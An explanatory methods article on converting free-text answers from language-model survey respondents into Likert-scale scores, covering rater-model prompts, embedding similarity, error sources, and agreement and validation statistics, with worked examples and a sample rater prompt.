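# Turning free-text answers from language models into scale scores: rater models and embedding similarity

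## Why a model's answer may come as text and need a number

Researchers now give survey questions to large language models, some to predict how people would answer and others to learn what attitudes the models themselves express. The models produce text, but most survey analysis uses numbers, so researchers have to convert the answers. For example, a model playing a shopper who has just seen a description of a new body wash might be asked how likely it is to buy the product and reply, "I'd probably buy it. I like that it's easy to use." A reader could fairly score that as a 4 or a 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes).

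*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a slightly longer version of this answer. A reader who imagines a casual conversation about shopping may take it to mean that a purchase is very likely, a 5, while another reader may take it to mean only likely, a 4. Neither is mistaken, because the text fits both ratings.

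People who fill in a questionnaire convert their own judgments into scale scores. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, summarizes a standard four-step account from survey psychology: the respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgment, and maps that judgment onto the scale. A free-text answer stops after the third step, so another person or program has to do the fourth.

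### The basic terms

The 1-to-5 scale in the example is a Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published the technique in 1932. A Likert scale is a set of answer options ordered from one extreme of an attitude to the other, most familiarly from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The options may not be evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

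A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a person with stated characteristics. In the prompt, a researcher might describe a 45-year-old woman with a tight household budget, show a product, and ask how likely she is to buy it. A few hundred such prompts, each describing a different person, make up a synthetic panel.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate program, called an embedding model, produces the list so that texts with related meanings lie close together. "I'd probably buy it" should therefore be closer to "I would likely purchase this" than to "The train leaves at noon". Embeddings are long. For example, one widely used OpenAI model returns 1,536 numbers for each text.

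Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, and a higher value means they are more alike. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be at right angles and have a similarity of 0.

A rating distribution gives a probability to each scale point instead of picking one. For the body-wash answer, it might give 0.05 to 3, 0.60 to 4 and 0.35 to 5, for a mean of 4.3. This preserves the uncertainty between 4 and 5, which a single number would lose. A distribution can also describe a whole panel, with each value being the share of respondents at that point.

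### Three routes to a number

The simplest method is direct rating, in which the researcher asks the model for a number instead of text. This takes little compute and leaves nothing to interpret. Its known weakness is that models tend to choose the middle of the scale. The models that Maier and colleagues tested on purchase intent mostly answered 3, and Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN* that two thirds of the models they tested favoured the middle category when a five-point scale had one.

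In rater-model scoring, one call to a model produces the text and a separate call rates it. The rater can be the same model with new instructions. Maier and colleagues told theirs to act as an expert in Likert ratings and gave it examples of which statements should get which number. The rater can also be a different model, or several models whose ratings the researcher combines.

Similarity scoring uses reference statements instead of a rater model. For a five-point scale, the researcher writes one statement per point, such as "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" for 1 and "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for 5. An embedding model turns the answer and the statements into embeddings, and the cosine similarities between the answer and each statement are converted into a rating distribution. The body-wash answer would ideally be closest to the statements for 4 and 5.

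*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of getting a closed answer from a model. Some read the model's probability for each option, some restrict its output to the listed options, and some let it write freely and classify the text afterwards.

### Simulating people and measuring models

Ahnert and colleagues also distinguish between simulating how people would answer, which is their aim, and evaluating the model itself. Much of the case for open-ended questions comes from researchers with the second aim. The two aims need different definitions of a correct score, but much of the literature overlooks the distinction.

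In a simulation, an answer of 4 is correct if the woman described in the prompt would have ticked 4. Researchers can rarely check what she would have ticked, so they often compare the distribution of the panel's answers with that of a real sample. Vera Pichardo points out that matching distributions can hide individual errors. Suppose one shopper would tick 2 and another 4, but their synthetic versions answer 4 and 2. The distributions match even though both answers are wrong. That may be good enough for estimating a product's average appeal, but not for finding out who would buy it.

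Free text has no inherent advantage for simulating survey respondents, since the human data usually come from people ticking boxes. On the four political surveys Ahnert and colleagues used, methods that restricted the model to the listed options came closest to the human answers overall. Using free text in a simulation therefore has to be justified by results, which may differ by topic.

When researchers measure a model's own attitudes, no human answer counts as the right one. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, notes that studies usually interpret a model's answers either with a scoring key, as in a political test that adds up points for left and right, or by comparison with a human population. The comparison describes where the model stands, so a model that differs from the American average has not made an error. A score is correct for this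 purpose if it matches what the text expresses and the model would produce that text in the setting the researcher cares about.

The second condition matters because forced and open answers can differ. The best-known demonstration, though its models are now outdated, is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four answer options and no neutral one. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 had pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, the ten models in the new experiment gave valid answers to between none and about three quarters of the propositions.

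Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed under most free-text ones. Mistral 7B did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

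Mislabelled texts cannot explain a gap of that size, because two of the researchers labelled 200 of the texts by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99% of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's. Instability is a more plausible explanation, since both models also reversed their answers after small changes of wording within a single format. But random variation alone would be unlikely to push every change in the same direction. The experiment does not separate the effect of format from the effect of the task, since writing a blog post is a different task from choosing an option.

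*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested a common shortcut for multiple-choice questions, which is to ignore the written reply and take the option letter that the model rates as its most probable first word. On 414 opinion questions, that letter differed from the option in the written reply in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for only part of the mismatch. Because both readings come from the same closed question, the result casts doubt on the shortcut but does not show that open questions bring out different opinions. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that the written answers were also more stable than the first-word letters when the researchers altered the questions.

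Newer models still show a gap between the answers they choose and the answers they write. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put contested political questions to seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), both as five-point choices and as open questions, and used three rater models to score the written answers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. Scoring error accounts for some of the remaining 29.4%. On 200 texts that people also scored, the raters' median was within one point of the human consensus 95% of the time but on the same side only 80.5% of the time. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues add that the two formats set the models somewhat different tasks.

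In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) use a short passage about a girl who finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy who fears failing because the subject is too hard. When asked which of them is bad at maths, the model Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from three options but wrote "The boy" when it was given no options. When asked to rate the statement that the boy is bad at maths on a five-point scale, it answered 1, strongly disagree. Across their full set of questions, they found that the format changed the measured bias enough to reverse some rankings.

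Which answer format to trust depends on how the model will be used. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) argues that real use of a model almost never resembles a neutral researcher asking it a forced-choice question. Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend testing models in the ways people are likely to use them and limiting claims to the settings tested. Even an accurate score of a model's stated attitude may predict its behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a case in which the model Mixtral scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but 5 out of 5 on a scenario that asked what it would do.

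Some replies also don't belong anywhere on the scale. When Röttger and colleagues examined 100 replies that had not picked an option, 63% argued both sides of the proposition, and 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion. Scoring such a reply as 3 records a refusal or a balanced overview as a moderate view, although a 3 may be right for a synthetic shopper who cannot decide.

### Errors in the text and errors in the conversion

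A wrong score in a simulation can have two causes. The text may not say what the real person would say, or the conversion may misread the text. Write *h* for the rating the person would give, *t* for the rating a careful reader would give the text, and *s* for the score that comes out of the conversion. Then

*s* − *h* = (*t* − *h*) + (*s* − *t*).

The first bracket is the error in the text and the second is the error in the conversion. (For an ambiguous answer, *t* is a distribution, but its mean is enough here.) Suppose the shopper would have ticked 2 and the model writes an enthusiastic answer that any reader would score as 4. Even a perfect conversion returns 4, which is two points too high because of the text. If the model instead writes "It's too expensive for me", which a reader would score as 2, and the conversion returns 3, the one-point error comes from the conversion.

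The two errors can also cancel. If the shopper would tick 3 but the text reads as a 4, a conversion that scores one point too low gives 3, which is right by accident. Replacing that conversion with a more accurate one would make the simulation look worse. Agreement with human data is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a conversion is, unless someone has also checked the scores against the texts.

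The text itself may be wrong before it is converted to a number. Maier and colleagues found that human participants' comments were typically short, often no more than "It's good", while the synthetic respondents gave detailed reasons and raised explicit objections. The longer answers may still imply the right rating, but they show that the model was not reproducing how these people write. The model will also write a fluent answer, and the conversion will return a number, on subjects where the training data contain little relevant discussion. Maier and colleagues caution that their method cannot supply valid preferences on such subjects.

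When the aim is to measure the model itself, *h* stands for the stance the model would express in the setting of interest, not a person's rating. The error in the text then arises when the test question draws out something else. The gap that Röttger and colleagues found is an error of this kind, because even a perfect reading of every multiple-choice answer would have missed what the same model wrote in a blog post.

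A conversion method can correct only the second error. Better reference statements or a better rater bring *s* closer to *t*, but they don't change *t*. To do that, the researcher has to change the model, the description of the person, the question or the product information. When rater-model scoring and similarity scoring are applied to the same texts, a difference between their results comes from the conversion. Switching from direct rating to either method also changes what the researcher asks the model to produce, so an improvement may be due as much to the writing as to the scoring.

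## How to judge whether the scores are faithful

Errors in the text and errors in its conversion to a score need different tests. Comparing each score with a human reading of the same text measures only the conversion error. A comparison between a whole synthetic panel and a human panel measures both errors together, and only in aggregate. Only the first test applies to a model's own attitudes, because there is no human panel to match them against.

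### Comparing each score with a human reading

Suppose human coders have rated ten answers, two at each scale point: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5. Scorer A scores them 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, and scorer B scores them 1, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 5, 3. The error on an answer is its score minus the coders' rating, and five measures summarize the errors.

| Measure | Calculation | Scorer A | Scorer B |
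|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of texts with no error | 40% | 60% |
| Within one point | Share of texts with an error of at most one point | 100% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the errors, ignoring their sign | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Signed bias | Average of the errors, keeping their sign | −0.6 | 0 |
| Error variance | Average squared distance of the errors from their own mean | 0.24 | 1.0 |

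The two scorers have the same mean absolute error but make different errors. Scorer A is one point too low on every text that the coders rated 2, 3 or 4. Scorer B has no bias, but it misses two texts by two points. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 for A and 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 for B. A low variance alone doesn't show that a scorer agrees with the coders, because a scorer that rated every text exactly one point too low would have a variance of 0 and never match them.

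*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reports a case of bias. A model rated how specific ten students' study goals were on a scale from 0 to 2. It matched the expert rating on three and was one point too high on the other seven, so every score was within one point but most were wrong. The model's explanation for one error showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which a clearer prompt could address.

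Whether a constant shift or random errors do more harm depends on the analysis. In a simulated regression, Fang and colleagues shifted every value of the predictor up by one point, and the estimated slope stayed at 0.49. Random errors in the same predictor reduced it to 0.29. But a constant shift does more harm to an estimate of a product's average appeal, because it moves the mean by the same amount, while random errors largely average out.

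The size of the errors matters too. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of one point, which usually reflect a blurred boundary between neighbouring categories, from errors of two or more, which suggest that the scorer has misunderstood the text or the concept. But a one-point error can turn mild agreement into neutrality. A program can also be within one point of the coders on most texts without reading them. If the coders rated 3% of the texts 1, 5% 2, 17% 3, 40% 4 and 35% 5, a program that always answered 4 would be within one point on 92% of them. It would match the coders exactly on 40%, so a useful scorer should have an exact match above 40% on those texts.

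Similarity scoring returns a distribution, so researchers have to reduce it to one number before they can calculate an exact match. Vera Pichardo takes the mean and rounds it. This works for a distribution with one peak, but a text whose probability is split evenly between 3 and 5 would get a 4, even though 4 has zero probability.

### Comparing a synthetic panel with a human panel

KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) similarity compares the cumulative shares of two distributions, meaning the share of ratings at or below each scale point. The table compares one human panel with two synthetic ones, in percentages.

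| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares | 3 | 5 | 17 | 40 | 35 |
| Human, cumulative | 3 | 8 | 25 | 65 | 100 |
| Crowded panel, shares | 0 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Crowded panel, cumulative | 0 | 5 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Gap from human | 3 | 3 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
| Spread panel, shares | 4 | 13 | 23 | 32 | 28 |
| Spread panel, cumulative | 4 | 17 | 40 | 72 | 100 |
| Gap from human | 1 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

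The largest gap for the crowded panel is 55 percentage points, at scale point 3, so its KS similarity is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The spread panel's largest gap is 15 percentage points, which gives 0.85.

Maier and colleagues chose the measure partly because it accounts for the order of the scale. It does so only to a degree, because it uses the height of the largest gap and ignores how many scale points the gap spans. If every person answered 5, a synthetic panel of all 4s and one of all 1s would both score 0. Adding up the gaps would instead put the two panels one point and four points from the human answers. By that measure, the crowded panel above is 0.96 points from the human panel, and the spread panel is 0.32 points from it.

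Correlation attainment asks whether the synthetic panel ranks products as people do. It starts from the correlation between synthetic and human mean ratings across a set of products, where 1 means the two sets of means lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. Even a second human survey would fall short of 1, so Maier and colleagues estimate how high a human survey would get:

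1. For each product, they split the people who rated it at random into two halves, a test half and a control half.
2. They draw a random sample of the same size from the product's synthetic panel.
3. They calculate the mean rating in each of the three groups.
4. Across all 57 products, they correlate the test means with the control means, and the test means with the synthetic means.
5. They repeat this 2,000 times, average each correlation, and divide the synthetic average by the human one.

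If the human halves correlated at 0.80 on average and the synthetic panel correlated with the test half at 0.60, attainment would be 75%.

The human correlation is lower when the products' means lie close together, because the luck of who lands in which half can then change their order. Let *V* be the variance of the products' true means, σ² the variance of individual ratings of one product, and *n* the number of people in each half. The expected correlation between the halves is roughly

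*V* / (*V* + σ²/*n*).

For the human distribution in the table, σ² is about 1, so with 80 people in each half σ²/*n* is 0.0125. If the true means had a standard deviation of 0.5, the halves would correlate at about 0.95. The correlation would fall to 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and to 0.44 with one of 0.1. These two smaller standard deviations are relevant to the purchase surveys, whose mean ratings clustered around 4.0. Maier and colleagues give the standard deviation of those ratings as 0.1 in their main text and 0.2 in their appendix.

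Maier and colleagues call the human correlation a theoretical maximum, but a synthetic panel could exceed it, because the control half contains sampling noise and a synthetic panel could in principle return the true mean of every product. With a standard deviation of 0.2, such a panel would correlate with the test half at 0.87, an attainment of 115%. An attainment of 90% therefore means that the panel did nearly as well as a repeat survey of half the size, not that it captured 90% of what could be predicted.

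### Why neither panel measure is enough

A method that ignores the product and always returns the average human distribution can get a high KS similarity, even though it cannot rank products. Suppose that average is the human distribution in the table, with a mean of 3.99, and that a less popular product gets ratings of 1 to 5 from 5, 8, 20, 38 and 29% of people, with a mean of 3.78. The largest cumulative gap between the two distributions is 8 percentage points, so the method's KS similarity for this product is 0.92. Because the method gives every product the same mean, its correlation with the human means is undefined, or close to zero once random sampling makes its means differ slightly.

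Something close to this happened when Maier and colleagues left the description of the person out of the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated nearly every product highly, as people had, and similarity scoring reached a KS similarity of 0.91. But correlation attainment was only 15.5% averaged over all sets of reference statements, and about 50% with the best set. A study that reports KS similarity should therefore also report the KS similarity that the average human distribution would get on the same surveys.

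Correlation attainment, by contrast, doesn't measure the level or spread of the ratings, so it would stay the same if every synthetic mean were a full point lower. Direct rating with GPT-4o, which mostly produced 3s, had an attainment of about 80% but a KS similarity of only 0.26.

A panel can also do well on both measures while many of its individual scores are wrong, because errors can cancel. This happened with the two shoppers whose synthetic versions swapped answers. Four of Scorer B's ten scores are wrong, but the ten still average 3.0, the same as the coders' ratings. Such errors have little effect on a ranking of products, but they weaken any analysis that relates people's scores to their age or income.

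*Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit of synthetic respondents, compared 30 people's answers to one survey question about attitudes to change with the answers 31 models gave when simulating them. The human mean was 2.07. One model answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, so its mean was within a tenth of a point of the human mean, but it also answered 2 for the woman who disliked change most, who had answered 4. Across the models, the average answer for each simulated person correlated with the real person's answer at only 0.05. With 30 people and one question, this is more an illustration than an estimate, but it shows that models can match the human mean without matching individuals' answers.

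Subgroup results can be wrong in the same way. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) cite an earlier political study in which synthetic and human answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at about 0.02 among independents in the 2020 data. They distinguish a panel with the wrong mix of people from one with the right mix but the wrong answers. Reweighting can correct the first problem if the panel includes enough people of each kind, but it can't correct the second. Anyone who plans to use subgroup results should calculate the panel measures within each subgroup.

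### Building a human-labelled sample

Researchers often do little or nothing to validate model scores against human readings. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed eight leading journals and found 27 papers that had prompted language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of those tasks. Some human samples were small, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Only four papers explained how they had extracted a number or category from the model's free text.

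The texts should come from the real task, written by the same model in response to the same questions and prompts. Both methods that Vera Pichardo tested were less accurate on model-written answers than on human-written ones, so a sample of human comments may make the conversion look more accurate than it is. Tigre and Souto argue that evidence about a synthetic panel applies only to one family of questions, model version, prompt, population and time. A new model version may write differently, so coders should check a fresh batch.

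At least two people should rate each text independently, using written rules with examples for each scale point. Desai and colleagues also recommend training the coders and discussing disagreements to sharpen the definition of the concept. The coders should see the question and the answer, but not the automatic score or the description of the simulated person, since either could influence how they read the text. They also need a way to mark refusals and answers that fit nowhere on the scale. Dropping such texts may bias the results if refusals cluster around certain topics.

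A random sample may contain too few texts at the ends of the scale. If 3% of answers deserve a 1, a random sample of 200 will include about six of them. The usual remedy is to use provisional model scores to find more. *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this for a category that its model assigned to 10.3% of responses. Selecting texts by the model's own label can inflate its agreement with the coders, so the paper also reports agreement on the 100 texts, out of 200, that were drawn at random.

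A balanced sample also changes the overall accuracy figure. Suppose a scorer matches the coders on 60% of the 1s, 2s and 3s and on 90% of the 4s and 5s. In a sample with equal numbers at each point, its exact-match rate is 72%. Weighting the scale points by the human shares used earlier raises the rate to 82.5%. The balanced rate measures how well the scorer handles the whole scale, while the weighted rate predicts its accuracy on a real panel with those shares.

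The smaller the sample, the larger a difference between two methods must be to be meaningful. An exact-match rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on 50 texts, and about 5.5 on 200.

Researchers must hold back part of the sample while they adjust the prompt, examples or reference statements. Otherwise, the version that looks best may just happen to suit the texts used to adjust it. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the labelled texts to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose between the finished candidates, and 20–30% for one final test. They also advise setting the required level of agreement in advance, based on what the later analysis needs. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from language models, followed a similar plan with 300 responses, each coded by two of eight people. It used 100 for development and compared its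 automatic coder with the other 200 only once.

### Coder agreement and the ceiling it sets

Raw agreement between coders can look high because some agreement happens by chance. If two coders each put a random 10% of texts in a rare category, they will agree on about 82% of texts. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two coders, subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. If these coders instead agreed on 88% of texts, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern in four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of labels, but chance-corrected agreement was below 0.45.

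That figure was Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles more than two coders and missing ratings. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For Likert ratings, researchers should use a version of kappa or alpha that counts large disagreements more heavily. In the example of the ten study goals, the average squared difference between the model's rating and the expert's was 0.7, and across all pairs of the 20 ratings it was 0.9. Alpha was therefore 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22, even though every model rating was within one point of the expert's.

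Coders' disagreement also limits how well any scorer can be expected to match them. Suppose two coders each choose the best-fitting point for 85% of texts and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 72 to 75% of texts. A scorer that matches one of them on 74% is then about as good as a coder, and a perfect scorer would match that coder on 85%. Vera Pichardo had one person's ratings for 69 texts and judged about 14 of them arguable, which gave an estimated ceiling of 87–90% for exact match. Checking that estimate with an agreement statistic would have required a second rater.

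Xu and colleagues asked two extra coders, who had not helped to create the reference labels, to rate a small set of texts, and used their errors to estimate how much of a model's error came from ambiguity in the task. The estimate differed by less than 1% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, but the formula makes a small difference likely. If people err on a share *h* of texts and the model on a share *m*, the estimate is *hm*/(*h* + *m*). With *h* at 20%, cutting the model's errors from 40% to 30% lowers the estimate only from 13.3% to 12%. Reporting the extra coders' error rate beside the model's would warn readers about ambiguity in much the same way, without relying on the formula.

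A more direct approach is to test whether a model can take a coder's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed such a test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, but it requires the same people to label every text. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*, which needs at least three human labels per text. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the model's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if the coders reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the model included must stay above 0.56.

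About 100 texts were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models across 20 datasets, and the models passed in 47% of combinations, even with the best prompting technique for each. They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the coders agree too little for a model to reproduce their coding. The allowance grows as human agreement falls, so vague coding rules make the test more lenient.

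## Scoring an answer with a rater model

A rater model's scores depend heavily on the prompt, so two studies may score the same texts differently even if both are described as using a language model to rate the answers.

### The procedure

Scoring one answer takes six steps.

1. Copy the answer by itself, without the description of the simulated person, the product information or the earlier conversation. A rater that sees "tight household budget" may lower its rating of an enthusiastic answer, and the score then no longer measures the text.
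2. Start a new model call with no history, and send one answer per call so that neighbouring answers cannot affect the rating.
3. State the question and the scale, using the labels that human respondents saw.
4. Give examples of answers with their ratings.
5. Tell the rater exactly what to return, ideally a single character.
6. Check the reply with a program, and store it only if it has the required form.

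This prompt applies the steps to the body-wash answer:

```
You are an expert in rating survey answers on Likert scales.

Survey question: "How likely are you to buy this product?"
Scale: 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes).

Rate the intention to buy that the respondent expresses. Ignore how
long, detailed or well written the answer is. If it gives reasons for
and against, rate the overall intention. Use X if the respondent
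refuses to answer, does not address the question or expresses no
position.

Examples:
"No, I'd never spend money on this."                     1
"I doubt it. What I have now works fine."                2
"I could go either way. I'd have to see it first."       3
"I'd probably get it next time I run out."               4
"Yes, I'm buying this as soon as the shops have it."     5
"I'm an AI, so I don't buy products."                    X

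Start of answer
I'd probably buy it. I like that it's easy to use.
End of answer

Reply with one character only: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or X.
```

The X option keeps refusals out of the average. An undecided shopper still gets a 3, so the prompt includes an example of a refusal and an example of an undecided answer. The share of X ratings belongs in the results, since many refusals could bias a product's mean. The prompt includes the question because an answer such as "Yes, definitely" is unclear without it, although Vera Pichardo found that two raters were slightly more accurate when it was left out.

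Parsing the rater's reply can introduce errors. A program that takes the first digit it finds will read "On a scale of 1 to 5, this is a 4" as a 1. It is safer to accept only the six permitted characters, repeat the call once if the reply is anything else, and pass the remaining failures to a person. Some model providers also let the researcher restrict the output to a fixed list. That list should include X, because otherwise the rater has to give every refusal a number.

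Maier and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their October 2025 study. They told the synthetic shoppers to reply briefly, then had a new instance of the same model rate each answer.

The rater ran at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At 1 the model draws each word in proportion to its probability, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Low values make ratings more repeatable, but even 0 does not guarantee identical results. When Vera Pichardo ran one rater twice at 0, all 69 ratings matched between runs. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with seven models at 0, and the two runs agreed on between 64% and 98% of items, depending on the model and the benchmark. A study should therefore report how often repeated runs of its rater give the same rating.

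### How examples move the boundaries

Maier and colleagues found that without examples, their rater's ratings bunched together much as they had when the researchers asked for a number directly. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the leading models, so it is worth testing whether a newer rater still needs examples.

The examples also determine where one scale point ends and the next begins. In the prompt above, "I'd probably get it next time I run out" is the example for 4, so the body-wash answer will almost certainly get a 4 too. If the researcher had instead used that sentence as the example for 5 and "I might try it if it were on offer" as the example for 4, the body-wash answer would probably get a 5. If 30% of the panel wrote answers like it, the panel's mean would rise by 0.3, which is more than the standard deviation of the product means in the purchase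 surveys. The ranking of the products could also change if some get more of these answers than others.

Either version is consistent with the scale, which has labels only at its ends, so the researcher has to find out where people separate one score from the next. One way is to take the examples from answers on which human coders agreed, using only the part of the labelled sample set aside for developing the prompt. Choosing examples because they bring the synthetic panel closer to a human panel is riskier. The rating errors may only be cancelling errors in the synthetic answers, and may stop doing so when the shoppers' model or the product changes.

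Examples can also carry unintended clues. If the only example that mentions price has a rating of 2, the rater may treat any mention of price as a sign of reluctance. Varying the reasons given in the examples across scale points, or leaving out most of those reasons, reduces that risk. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether the score attached to a sample answer can itself bias raters, by giving them sample answers with scores from 1 to 5.

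*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on examples. In one of its datasets, models rated the fear or worry in 334 real answers to an open survey question about immigration. Five randomly chosen examples raised the rank correlation with human judgments from 0.63 to 0.81 for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.81 to 0.87 for the larger 72B version. Choosing examples to represent particular scale points was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

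The examples sometimes improved a model's ranking but made its scores less accurate, which a researcher who checks only the rank correlation would miss. When Llama 3.1 8B rated speeches by members of Congress for grandstanding, the five examples raised its rank correlation with the human scores from 0.57 to 0.61. But its typical error (root mean squared error) against those scores also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

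### Choosing the rater and the labels

Using the same model to write and rate answers is convenient, but both steps may share a quirk. If a model uses "fairly keen" more strongly than most people do, it may also read the phrase that way, and its ratings would not reveal the problem. A different model might not share that quirk but may well share others, since developers train their models on similar text. In Vera Pichardo's test, GPT-4o made much the same errors on Claude's texts as Claude did.

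The choice of rater model affects the scores. Licht and colleagues found that models often agreed only moderately with one another, even when they came from the same company. A larger model is not always safer. Kim and colleagues found that the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more sensitive to the direction of the scale than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks. It makes sense to choose the model that is most accurate on the human-labelled sample, and the researcher should then keep to one fixed version of it.

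Scale labels can be generic or specific to the question. Vera Pichardo compared a generic scale, running from "Strongly Disagree/Very Negative" to "Strongly Agree/Very Positive", with labels that suited each question, such as "Very dissatisfied" and "Very satisfied". Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference rating on 87% of 69 human-written answers with either set of labels, though it missed different answers with each. GPT-4o matched 83% with generic labels and 80% with specific ones, a difference of two answers, and every error by either model was a single point.

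These results suggest that rater models work well with generic labels when the top of the scale is clearly the positive end, as with satisfaction or trust. They are weaker evidence for a question such as "How worried are you about crime?", where a high rating expresses a negative feeling. Specific labels are the better default because they take very little effort to write and remove the ambiguity.

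### One rating, a stated distribution or a weighted average

A single whole-number score loses the uncertainty between neighbouring points. Models lose more information by favouring certain numbers, a pattern called heaping. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. Other models favoured other numbers, so the shape of the distribution of scores depended more on the rater than on the texts.

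Some of the lost detail is still there in the model's probabilities. Before a model writes a token (a unit of text, such as a short word or a digit), it assigns a probability to every possible token. The researcher can read these probabilities for the digits on the scale and average the digits accordingly. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of digit *k*, the weighted score on a five-point scale is

*s* = [1·*p*(1) + 2·*p*(2) + 3·*p*(3) + 4·*p*(4) + 5·*p*(5)] / [*p*(1) + *p*(2) + *p*(3) + *p*(4) + *p*(5)].

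The denominator corrects for probability that the model gives to tokens outside the scale. For the body-wash answer, suppose the model gives 0.08 to "3", 0.55 to "4", 0.32 to "5" and 0.05 to everything else. The score is

(3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.32) / 0.95 = 4.04 / 0.95 = 4.25.

A more hesitant answer might get probabilities of 0.35 for "3", 0.55 for "4" and 0.05 for "5", for a weighted score of 3.68. A rater that returned only its most probable digit would give both answers a 4. If the digits together have a low probability, the model would probably have written something else, perhaps a refusal, and the score means little. The probability of X is worth checking for the same reason.

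Temperature also changes how likely each rating is. At 0.3, a model raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Among valid ratings for the body-wash answer, this raises the chance of a 4 from 58% to 86% and cuts the chance of a 5 from 34% to 14%. Ratings from a setup like the one in Maier and colleagues' study will therefore lose much of the uncertainty in the model's probabilities, which tends to narrow the distribution for a panel. If a provider does not reveal the probabilities, a researcher can run the rater many times at a temperature of 1 and average the valid ratings. This average approaches the weighted score as the number of runs grows.

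Licht and colleagues tested weighting on the 334 survey answers, 935 campaign advertisements and 3,499 congressional statements. Human coders had compared the texts in pairs, for example by choosing the more negative of two advertisements. A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turned these choices into a score for each text. It gives text *i* a position *z*ᵢ such that the probability of coders choosing *i* over *j* is

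*e*^(*z*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*z*ᵢ) + *e*^(*z*ⱼ)),

so a text one unit above another would win about 73% of comparisons. Licht and colleagues then compared the scores from five open-weight models with these positions on 100 texts from each dataset.

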